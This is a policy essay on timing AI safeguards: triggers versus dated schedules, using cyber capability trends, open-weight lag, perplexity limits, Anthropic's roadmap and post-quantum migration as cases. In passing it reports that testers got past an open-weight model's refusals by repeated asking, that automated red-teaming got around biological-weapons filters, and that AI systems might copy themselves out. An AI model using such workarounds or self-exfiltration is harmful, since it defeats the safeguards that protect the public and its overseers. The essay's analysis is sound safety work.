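The number of doublings in this jump is hard to estimate because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks couldn't show the upper limit of its ability. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The results are good evidence that capability can rise suddenly between tests, but a planner can't use them to decide whether to allow for one doubling or three.

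A gate on release solves this problem if the developer tests every version before releasing it. But because the jump left no time to prepare, the developer in the example would hold back a finished model for the whole nine-month lead time.

More frequent tests can also help. Training a large model takes months, and an apparent jump between two releases may be steady improvement over that time. Evaluators who test checkpoints during training could see the model approaching the trigger level before it is finished. They would not see a sudden jump between checkpoints coming, so the margin should still allow for jumps.

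### When the danger is outside the gate

A review triggered by a model's release does not cover what the developer does with the model before then. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example of harm during testing. Internal use may also become more important. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to get more of a model's economic value from their own research, and less from selling access to customers, as AI research becomes automated. A company might then use its most capable model for months without releasing it, and so without triggering a review.

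An earlier gate, such as OpenAI's safety review before internal use, can cover this period. But evaluators have to run a model to find out whether it is safe to run, so the safeguards for testing, such as isolated computers and limits on network access, have to be in place before anyone knows what the model can do.

Competitors are harder to deal with. Unless every developer follows the same gate, one company's gate protects the public only until a rival reaches the same capability level.

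The problem is most serious with *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that their developers can't monitor users, ban them, or withdraw a model after releasing it. Users can often remove its safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

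Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag at four months for 2026 up to late May, on an index of general capability. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and was comparable on the longer simulated attacks to one released almost seven months earlier.

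In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber for GLM-5.3, a newer model. This doesn't necessarily mean the lag had grown since the spring, because Epoch's May figure was for general capability and AISI uses different cyber tests. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 at developing cyberattacks but remained well behind the leading US models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block such work.

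This lag is how long everyone else has to prepare after a trigger fires at a leading company. Suppose the best closed model reaches the harm threshold for cyber today, and its developer already has filters in place. In four to seven months, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model with no effective filter. If hospitals need twelve months to secure their networks and start today, they will finish five to eight months too late, even though the company had its filters ready on time.

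A trigger with a margin gives the hospitals more time, because they have the months the margin lasts as well as the lag. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months equals 0.9 to 1.5 doublings of extra margin. But the hospitals benefit only if somebody tells them when the trigger fires. A company that quietly switches on its filters protects its own customers' use of the model but leaves everyone else unaware that they should prepare.

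A gate at the leading company may make little difference to the hospitals. If the company pauses for nine months and open-weight developers are four months behind, they catch up after four months, unless the pause slows them down too. For the remaining five months, the company is holding back a capability that anyone can download. To prevent this, a gate would have to apply to open-weight developers too, and they would have to test before release because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

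### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen society's defences.

Toner distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models and restricting a fixed level of capability. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies can do it and a government can keep track of them. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. She estimates that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. The ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus is a fixed level, so keeping it from spreading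 would require increasingly intrusive controls over more and more people.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling AI development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend complementing such control with adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread.

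In cybersecurity, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their defences and building defensive software with the best available models. In biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases. She offers these as illustrations rather than expert recommendations. Several would take far longer than switching on a filter, so the length of the buffer matters.

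She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities, and researchers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning of what models will soon be able to do. By her account, the buffer for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, had already begun when she wrote, because companies' tests suggested that models were close to it. A trigger can be useful even if the company that sets it can't control who eventually gets the capability, as long as it also publicly signals that the buffer has begun.

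Toner doesn't claim that the buffers will be long enough. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive at once. She also notes that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A gate on new releases couldn't stop this, and the buffer for that capability could disappear overnight.

### Moving the trigger earlier

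Lowering the trigger level gives more time for slow safeguards, leaves room for sudden jumps in capability and lengthens the buffer for everybody else. But it is hard to choose a lower level that still indicates danger. A trigger at seven-and-a-half-minute tasks would have left three years to secure model weights, but hardly anyone would have accepted such a modest ability as a reason to build shielded data centres. A planner who sets a lower trigger has to rely more on a forecast that the dangerous capability will follow.

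OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement has been criticised for firing far too late. Its leading indicator, mentioned earlier, already requires a model to outdo the best human researchers. The 2025 framework also has a lagging indicator, which is met when AI progress runs at five times the normal pace for several months. If "several" means six, AI will have made two and a half years' worth of normal progress by the time the lagging indicator is met. With a normal doubling time of four months, that is 7.5 doublings, more than the distance from today's models to the harm threshold in the worked example.

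A gate wouldn't help much with this, because most of the growth it should prevent would happen before it closed. One critic suggests stopping when models can do tasks that take people two months, with an independent body deciding whether they can. That rule would be clearer, but evaluators would need tasks hundreds of hours long to apply it, and METR has struggled to measure performance on much shorter tasks. A high threshold makes false alarms less likely and may still be useful for confirming that something extraordinary has happened, but a developer can't rely on it to leave time to prepare.

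### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that doesn't depend on any particular dangerous task. In an essay published by OpenAI, he argues that developers should share a measure called *perplexity* and agree on limits based partly on it.

Developers begin building a language model with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability p₁ to the token that actually comes first, p₂ to the one that comes second, and so on for N tokens, then

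log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower value means better predictions. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, or 2.2 tokens at a log-perplexity of 0.80. The table gives the values Pachocki reports for OpenAI's models on the company's own code, and the abilities he associates with them.

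| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | A recent model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit they won't pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete standard. They would then set the next limit. This is a gate, but its trigger is general progress in pretraining. PYMNTS points out that Pachocki gives no value for the first limit and no date. A News reports that OpenAI's proposal for common rules, made eight days later, would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

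The measure has some advantages for a schedule. A developer can calculate it without recruiting volunteers or hiring experts to time long tasks, and Pachocki expects it to remain informative after today's benchmarks become too easy. A developer could also use it to anticipate an ability that nobody has thought to test for. For example, Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

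That ignorance is also the proposal's main weakness. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular capabilities would appear at particular values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. A planner who wants a margin below a harm threshold must know roughly where the threshold is. If nobody can say at what perplexity a model becomes able to coach a novice through making a weapon, a limit of 0.72 might be far too cautious or might already be too late.

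Perplexity can also fail to reflect progress at all. On thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. A trigger based on perplexity alone would therefore not have fired during one of the largest changes in what AI can do.

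Results are also hard to compare across companies, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the result for the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could make this comparison only because it used OpenAI's test data and tokens. A limit that applied to every company would need a common test that no developer could train on.

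Even for one company, equal drops in perplexity may not bring equal gains in capability. Some text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in intelligence. A fixed margin of 0.05 might therefore last through several modest advances at first but only one large advance later, giving less protection when models are most capable.

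Perplexity seems more useful for deciding when to test more than for deciding when to stop. For example, developers could agree to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests, including on checkpoints, each time log-perplexity fell by 0.02. This would help evaluators notice sooner if capabilities jumped during pretraining, and no one would have to predict which capabilities would emerge. They would still need regular tests to catch progress from other kinds of training.

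If the proposal is used as a gate, slow progress on safeguards could also be a problem. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with monitoring and alignment (getting models to do what people intend) too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. If he is right, developers would reach the limit well before they had the tools to go past it, and would have to wait a long time.

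### Preparing for the wrong threat

The case against early triggers is that people who build a safeguard before seeing the danger may build the wrong one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's early focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect less glamorous improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He had promoted this focus himself, and now better understands how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers. He also expects that some risks may not appear until AI is highly advanced, which would make them hard to study and fix beforehand.

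Experts who agree on the threat may still disagree about the safeguard. RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists, who broadly agreed on the two lowest security levels but disagreed increasingly about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. A company that spends years building to SL5 is therefore taking a large risk on a question that experts haven't settled.

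Thiergart and colleagues say the right building standards depend on whether a company mainly fears the theft of weights or also fears sabotage and AI systems that act on their own. Their first draft contains no measures specifically against an AI system that tries to copy itself out, though they think many defences against foreign governments would also help against this.

This objection is strongest for safeguards that are specific to one danger and quick to build. A filter against weapons advice has to recognise the requests that would really help a novice, and its designers learn a lot from seeing what a capable model gets right and wrong. If the filter takes six months to build, waiting for some of that evidence may be worth the risk. The objection is weaker for safeguards that are slow to build and useful against several threats, such as better-protected chips or hospital networks with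 fewer known flaws. Waiting for evidence about the exact threat could use up the years needed to build them.

RAND's security advice suggests a way to limit the risk of a wrong guess. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before paying for the next, because the measures become much more expensive. But a company that has to rise several levels within a few years should start the measures that can't be done quickly while it works on the lower levels. For a developer, that could mean fixing ordinary security weaknesses and negotiating with chipmakers now, and leaving the most disruptive restrictions on its researchers until there is better evidence that it needs them.

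## How dated schedules work, and whether the dates hold

Shielded buildings, new chips and staff vetting take years, so a company has to start on them before any test shows that it needs them. A calendar-based schedule allows this because work starts on a set date regardless of test results. But somebody has to forecast when the danger will come, and people have to keep to the date even when other work seems more urgent.

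### From a forecast to a date

To set a date, a planner forecasts when capability will reach the harm threshold. The forecast needs a probability for each possible month, not just the most likely month, because the planner also has to choose how much risk of lateness to accept. In the worked example, the threshold is six doublings away, and capability reaches it in month 24, 28.2, 48 or 72, depending on which of the four doubling times is right. Suppose the planner gives these cases probabilities of 10, 20, 45 and 25 percent. The table compares three dates, with a lead time of nine months.

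| Safeguard due | Latest start | Chance that it is late | Average time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | Month 15 | 0% | 0 months |
| Month 28 | Month 19 | 10% | 0.4 months |
| Month 48 | Month 39 | 30% | 6.4 months |

Moving the date from month 24 to month 28 gains four months at little risk. Moving it to month 48 gains another twenty months but makes the average time without protection sixteen times as long. Month 48 is also the most likely arrival date, so a planner who prepares for the most likely case accepts a 30 percent risk, perhaps without noticing.

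The planner then subtracts the lead time to find when work has to start. The lead time is also a forecast. If a nine-month project could take thirteen, a team that starts in month 15 may finish in month 28, four months late in the fastest case. Subtracting thirteen months instead of nine moves the start to month 11.

When the planner publishes the date, it helps to publish some earlier milestones too. If month 48 is the only public date, outsiders can't tell in month 40 whether anybody began the work in month 39.

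After that, the planner has to keep revising the date. Suppose the date is set for month 48, but capability doubles every four months. By month 12 models can do eight-hour tasks, and evaluators establish this in month 15. The planner can still bring the date forward to month 24, but only by starting the nine-month project immediately. If the planner reviews the forecast every two years, the first review comes in month 24, when the danger is already present.

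Revising a date based on test results therefore brings back some of the dependence on tests that a date is supposed to avoid, because the results must be accurate and prompt, as with a trigger. If planners never revise the date, they need the original forecast to be right.

### What planners gain from a date

A fixed date lets finance departments budget years in advance. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as the target for moving its computer systems to encryption that quantum computers can't break. A year later, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies take 'most important' first step with inventorying cryptography*, officials were working out how to show the cost in the president's budget requests for the next 10 to 12 years, and wanted to use the government's purchasing power to get accurate prices into contracts. If the move had depended on a trigger instead of a date, they would not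 have known which year's budget should include the money.

Suppliers also benefit, because a company that sells servers to the government can design its next product for a 2030 deadline, whereas designing for a test result that may never come would be a gamble. Agencies can save money by upgrading when they would be replacing equipment anyway. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, directs them to build the new encryption into their existing hardware replacement schedules.

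A deadline set by date doesn't depend on a test result, so a company has less reason to understate what its models can do. It may still be tempted to declare unfinished work complete.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic published its first Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, alongside the policy that dropped the implied pause. The roadmap is a public list of safety goals, nearly all with target dates. In the 19 October version, Anthropic (2026) says it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including energy, weapons and AI. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then.

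The goals aren't binding. Anthropic hopes publishing them will get many departments to cooperate on work that none of them could finish alone. The table lists the original targets and what happened to them. It draws partly on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed or changed. *Red-teaming* means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses, and Claude's constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

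| Goal | Original target | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Finished by 8 July |
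| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Finished |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Red-teaming that outperforms outside hackers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still due |
| Central records of development work, monitored by AI | 1 January 2027 | Still due |
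| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Still due, with two areas added |

In October Anthropic also added two policy goals. The first is a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, due on 15 December 2026. The second is a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027. Anthropic can also meet the second goal by explaining why it decided not to publish a framework.

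Red-teaming is the clearest success. Anthropic already paid outsiders who found ways around its biological weapons filters, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them combined. It had only moderate confidence that this was possible. It compared its automated system with the outsiders' results on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished almost three months early. It designed the comparison and judged the result itself, but it had published the standard in advance.

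Anthropic had more trouble with the mock research environment, which was meant to show how its work would change under extreme security, with isolated networks and comparable physical protection. In May it moved the first phase back by four and a half months, slightly longer than one doubling of capability if capability doubles every four months. It wanted the staff to work on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It had also begun to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

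That may well have been a sensible use of staff, but isolated networks are one of the slow safeguards for which a date should be most useful. Anthropic also narrowed the project before meeting the new date. It says it built prototypes and listed the controls it would need, but did not focus on physical security, again "in favor of other work".

Anthropic retired the alignment goal 18 days after it was due, without a replacement. It had done much of what it promised, including regular assessments of its models against the constitution, but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a fair reason to stop. But Anthropic had expected to have consistent alignment audits in place before AI could automate research. The October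 roadmap still lists them among the things to have in place by then, but sets no dated goal for them.

On thezvi, Mowshowitz calls the policy behind the roadmap a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Anthropic can change either document at any time, so readers have to trust the company. He also objects that the measures due before automated research address theft, misuse and badly behaved models but leave out what he sees as the main danger, very rapid growth in capability. Williams and Freund are more favourable. They say the roadmap, unlike the old policy's higher levels, has concrete near-term goals, so outsiders can more easily judge how realistic the plans are and how much progress the company has made.

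The record so far supports Williams and Freund on this point, since anyone can fill in the table above from public documents. It is weaker evidence that calendar-based schedules get the necessary safeguards built. Anthropic describes its goals as ambitious but achievable, so it should be able to meet most of them. It seems to have chosen them mainly by what its staff could finish by early 2027, whereas a planner working back from a harm threshold would choose them by what has to be finished by then. Such a planner would probably include protection against theft by the most capable states, which is not among Anthropic's goals.

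### Encryption and quantum computers

Governments have more experience with dated safeguards against another technology that doesn't exist yet, quantum computers powerful enough to break widely used encryption. When two computers exchange private data over the internet, they usually agree on a secret key using *public-key cryptography*, which depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Such a quantum computer could solve them, so an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once one is built.

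Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the planning problem to an inequality. Data will be exposed if

secrecy period + migration time > time until the machine exists

The secrecy period is how long the data has to stay private, and the migration time is how long an organisation needs to replace its encryption. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to migrate and has to keep its records private for twenty. Just before it finishes migrating, it sends a record with the old encryption. That record has to stay private until thirty years from now. If the machine exists in fifteen years, an attacker who has stored the record can read it for the last fifteen years of its secrecy period.

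A trigger can't give the hospital thirty years' warning. If the government waited for somebody to build the machine, attackers would read the hospital's traffic for the ten years it took to migrate. Even if the hospital could migrate overnight, they could still read the previous twenty years of records. A trigger at an earlier stage of quantum hardware would help, but it would have to fire thirty years before the machine to protect all the records, and no hardware test is likely to give reliable warning that early. In terms of the timing conditions, the required margin is larger than the whole remaining distance, so the hospital should start migrating now.

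This is a strong argument for dates in cryptography, but only part of it applies to AI. A weapons filter can start working on the day a model becomes dangerous and still give full protection, because the harmless answers the model gave earlier don't become dangerous later. Model weights are more like encrypted records. A thief who copies the weights keeps them and may later find a way to make the model more capable, so protection added after the theft is useless.

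#### The official deadlines

US policy now has different dates for different systems. Executive Order 14412, signed on 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), requires the government's most important systems to use quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on keys by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. Signatures show who issued a message or a software update. Their later date makes sense because recording data in advance doesn't help an attacker, who generally can't forge a signature until a capable quantum computer exists.

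OMB's memo divides the work into five phases, from listing vulnerable systems in 2026 and 2027 to moving the remaining ones by 2035. The executive order also requires regulators to propose a rule that would give many government contractors until the end of 2030. On 27 October the US standards agency, NIST (2026), published its final report on the transition. NIST will discourage the old methods after 2030 and prohibit them under its standards after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

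Other governments have set dates too, including Australia, which plans to finish its post-quantum migration by 2030 (GSMA, *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*). In *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, Ivezic (2026) counts milestones in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier ones, so public dates can move earlier as well as later.

The deadlines leave little time to switch to quantum-resistant encryption. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the first standards to full use. NIST published the first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, so at the same pace this change would finish between 2034 and 2044. The government wants its most important systems to change their key agreement in just over six years, and everything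 else in about eleven.

#### When the machine might come

Forecasts for the machine differ by well over a decade. In March 2026 Google predicted that it could come as soon as 2029, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats*. In an October report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited experts who see a low probability of such a machine within ten years, according to The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026). These views don't strictly conflict, because Google was describing an early possibility. GAO's report is a public version of one from September 2025, so its evidence may be older than Google's prediction.

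ExecutiveGov's *GAO* explains that the estimates vary because nobody knows how fast the number of *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer, will grow, or how many an attacker will need. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common type of encryption key would take 20 million qubits. In 2025, Gidney, who works at Google, lowered the estimate to under one million, in exchange for a longer running time. This more than twentyfold drop came from better methods alone, so a forecast based only on hardware growth would have missed it.

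The table applies Mosca's reasoning to records that must stay private for ten years, assuming that the government meets its deadlines and that attackers record everything.

| Machine exists from the end of | Records at risk in systems that migrate by the end of 2030 | Records at risk in systems that migrate by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Those sent from 2020 to 2030 | Those sent from 2020 to 2035 |
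| 2035 | Those sent from 2026 to 2030 | Those sent from 2026 to 2035 |
| 2045 | None | None |

If Google's early date is right, even the faster deadline comes a year too late to protect new messages, and eleven years of records are at risk. If the machine comes in 2045, both deadlines are early enough. For many systems, being early then mostly means replacing equipment sooner than necessary, which helps explain why governments could agree on dates despite such uncertain forecasts. An early AI safeguard is harder to justify this way if it blocks legitimate research for years.

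#### Have the dates produced any work?

So far the US dates have produced plans and lists more than new encryption. In December 2023 an official said that the civilian government had its first comprehensive, though imperfect, inventory of vulnerable encryption. But when GAO examined 24 agencies between February 2024 and September 2025, it found that only one had a satisfactory inventory of its priority systems, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. Twenty-two had incomplete inventories, and one had none. Eighteen agencies said that they lacked expertise in cryptography. None had tested the new encryption on its own systems or properly estimated how much money it needed. The government estimated that moving its priority systems to the new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion, much of it for replacing old systems that can't support the new methods.

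A distant deadline may have contributed to this. Officials at 15 agencies told GAO that it was too early to use automated tools to find vulnerable encryption, or that they were waiting for another agency to recommend tools. With a 2035 target, an agency could put off the inventory in 2024 and still appear to be on schedule. But if the migration takes ten years, it had to begin by about 2025.

The June 2026 order may do better because it requires action much sooner. Each agency had to name a person in charge within 30 days and, under OMB's memo, submit a migration plan within 120. GAO's audit ended before any of this, so it can't show whether the new deadlines are working. The order also makes the work depend on available funds. An agency that misses the 2030 date will have to explain itself to the White House and Congress, but outsiders can't sue to enforce the order.

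### The EU's high-risk duties

Legislators can change a date written into law before it takes effect, though such a date should be harder to move than a company's goal. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, is an example. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The original law applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

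The EU AI Act depends on technical standards to turn general duties into requirements an engineer can check. If a company follows an official standard, regulators presume it complies with the duties the standard covers. But the European standards bodies fell behind schedule. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

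The Commission wanted to replace the fixed dates with a trigger. Once it had confirmed that standards or other aids to compliance were available, companies would have six months to comply for sensitive uses and twelve months for regulated products. Without that confirmation, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission said it proposed the change because standards were late and national authorities had been appointed slowly, and argued that complying without this support would raise companies' costs.

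The European Parliament and the member states accepted the delay but rejected the trigger, because they wanted companies to know in advance when the duties would begin. The law they adopted in 2026 turns the Commission's two latest possible start dates into fixed ones, which delays the duties by sixteen months for sensitive uses and by twelve for products.

The two versions have different effects only if the standards are ready early. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 January 2027, its version would have started the duties for hiring systems on 1 July, five months earlier than the adopted law does. If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027, the duties start on the same day under both versions. The fixed dates give companies certainty, but they can never protect the public sooner than the Commission's plan would have, and they may do so later.

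Neither version depended on how capable AI had become. The Commission's trigger would have measured whether companies had what they needed to comply, so it would have adjusted the schedule to the lead time but not to the distance to the harm threshold. That may be acceptable for rules on hiring software, which is already in use and whose harms don't depend on future capabilities. It would be a poor basis for scheduling safeguards against biological weapons, because a dangerous capability can arrive before the standards are finished.

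The case also shows how companies bound by a deadline can get it postponed. They couldn't change the law themselves, but as the deadline approached they could point out that the standards were missing. They can make the same argument in late 2027 if the standards are late again.

### Missed dates and outdated ones

Supporters of dates can reply that a missed public date is at least easy to see. Outsiders can't tell whether a trigger should have fired without test results that companies often keep private, and they may have to interpret a score that could mean 11 hours or 270. They can check whether Anthropic met a target of 15 May by reading its log of changes, which is detailed enough to record the correction of a mistyped deadline. Auditors can check governments in the same way. GAO was able to check 24 agencies against the same list of tasks without first deciding when a quantum computer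 would arrive.

This is a real advantage, but only for goals that outsiders can check, such as encryption on a government website. Outsiders can see that the EU's duties did not start in August 2026, but they can't easily tell whether Anthropic's mock research environment was "broadly achieved", since the company wrote the goal, did the work and graded it. For work inside a company, an independent reviewer would have to confirm the result.

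Legal force doesn't guarantee that a date will hold either. Of the three cases, the EU's binding date moved back furthest, by up to sixteen months, while Anthropic's voluntary security target moved back by four and a half months. The US quantum deadlines moved earlier. Three cases can't establish a rule, but companies have more reason to fight a deadline when missing it can lead to fines. Legislators can make delays less likely by getting the necessary standards written well before the date.

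A deadline that has become too late is harder to notice than one that is missed. The 2035 target for quantum-resistant encryption was set in 2022. Since then, the estimated number of qubits needed to break current encryption has fallen sharply, and Google has named 2029 as a possible year for a machine that can do it. In June 2026 the government brought the date forward for its most important systems but kept 2035 for the rest. An agency that finishes the remaining systems in 2035 will have met its deadline even if such a machine has existed for years.

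Anthropic's roadmap may have the same problem. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) called fully automated or dramatically faster research plausible "as soon as early 2027", and it repeated this in the October version. On 10 November, the company declared, based on a forecast, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI research. That threshold is worded differently from the roadmap, so the declaration doesn't settle whether the capability described in the roadmap has arrived. But two of the goals Anthropic wanted to reach before that capability arrived, automated attack investigations and AI-monitored records of its own development work, were not due for another seven weeks. If Anthropic finishes both on 1 January 2027, its log will list them as met on time even if the capability came first.

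## How wrong growth forecasts have been

Calendar-based safeguards depend on forecasts of AI capability, which have been wrong by months and sometimes by years, some too early and others too late. A forecast can be wrong about how fast capability grows, the shape of the growth curve, or the level at which capability becomes dangerous.

### Three kinds of error

In the worked example, the harm threshold is six doublings away. Capability reaches it in month 48 if it doubles every eight months, but in month 28 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A planner who expects the slower rate and gets the faster one sets a date 20 months too late. The error grows in proportion to the number of doublings, so with twelve to go it would be about 40 months.

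An error about where the threshold lies, unlike an error in the growth rate, doesn't grow with the length of the forecast. If models become dangerous one doubling sooner than the planner thought, the danger arrives eight months early, whether the planner had expected six doublings or twelve. This error may be harder to correct, though, because tests of new models can reveal a wrong growth rate, but rising scores don't show at which score people start to get hurt.

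The planner also assumed steady growth. If the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, six doublings take about 37 months instead of 48. The acceleration is hard to see early on, because after two doublings the accelerating trend is less than a month ahead of the steady one.

Growth can also come in steps. If a new model is two doublings above the trend, nobody can tell on the day it comes out whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a faster trend. If growth returns to its old rate, the threshold arrives 16 months sooner, and the planner has to move the date only once. If growth stays faster, the planner has to recalculate the whole remaining distance.

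### Cyber

In December 2025 the UK government published a November estimate by its AI Security Institute (AISI) that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, but it did not publish that figure until May. A planner who relied on public figures in March would therefore have set the date for a threshold six doublings away about 20 months later than AISI's latest estimate supported.

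The estimates come from a set of self-contained tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates the task length at which each model would succeed 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then fits an exponential curve to the results for the best models of their time.

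Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But by May, Mythos Preview and another new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. AISI could not say precisely by how much, because the new models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. The limit makes every model look weaker, and it probably makes growth look slower too, because recent models gain the most from more tokens.

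A separate study by the research firm Lyptus shows how much results depend on the token budget. Using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, it found that AI offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time at 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and at 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. That difference is almost 1.8 doublings, or ten months of growth at the study's faster rate, and an attacker could gain that much by spending more money on the same model.

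AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the two new models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one. The two possibilities give very different dates for reaching a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold was six doublings away and a new model jumps two doublings at once. The remaining four doublings would take 19 months if the jump was isolated and the February rate still holds, but 12 months if capability now doubles every three months.

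A planner who watched only general measures of AI capability might have missed the jump. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview was close to the trend on Epoch AI's broader capability index. He meant this as a reason for calm about AI in general, but it is also a reason to forecast each misuse domain from its own tests.

#### AISI's failed prediction

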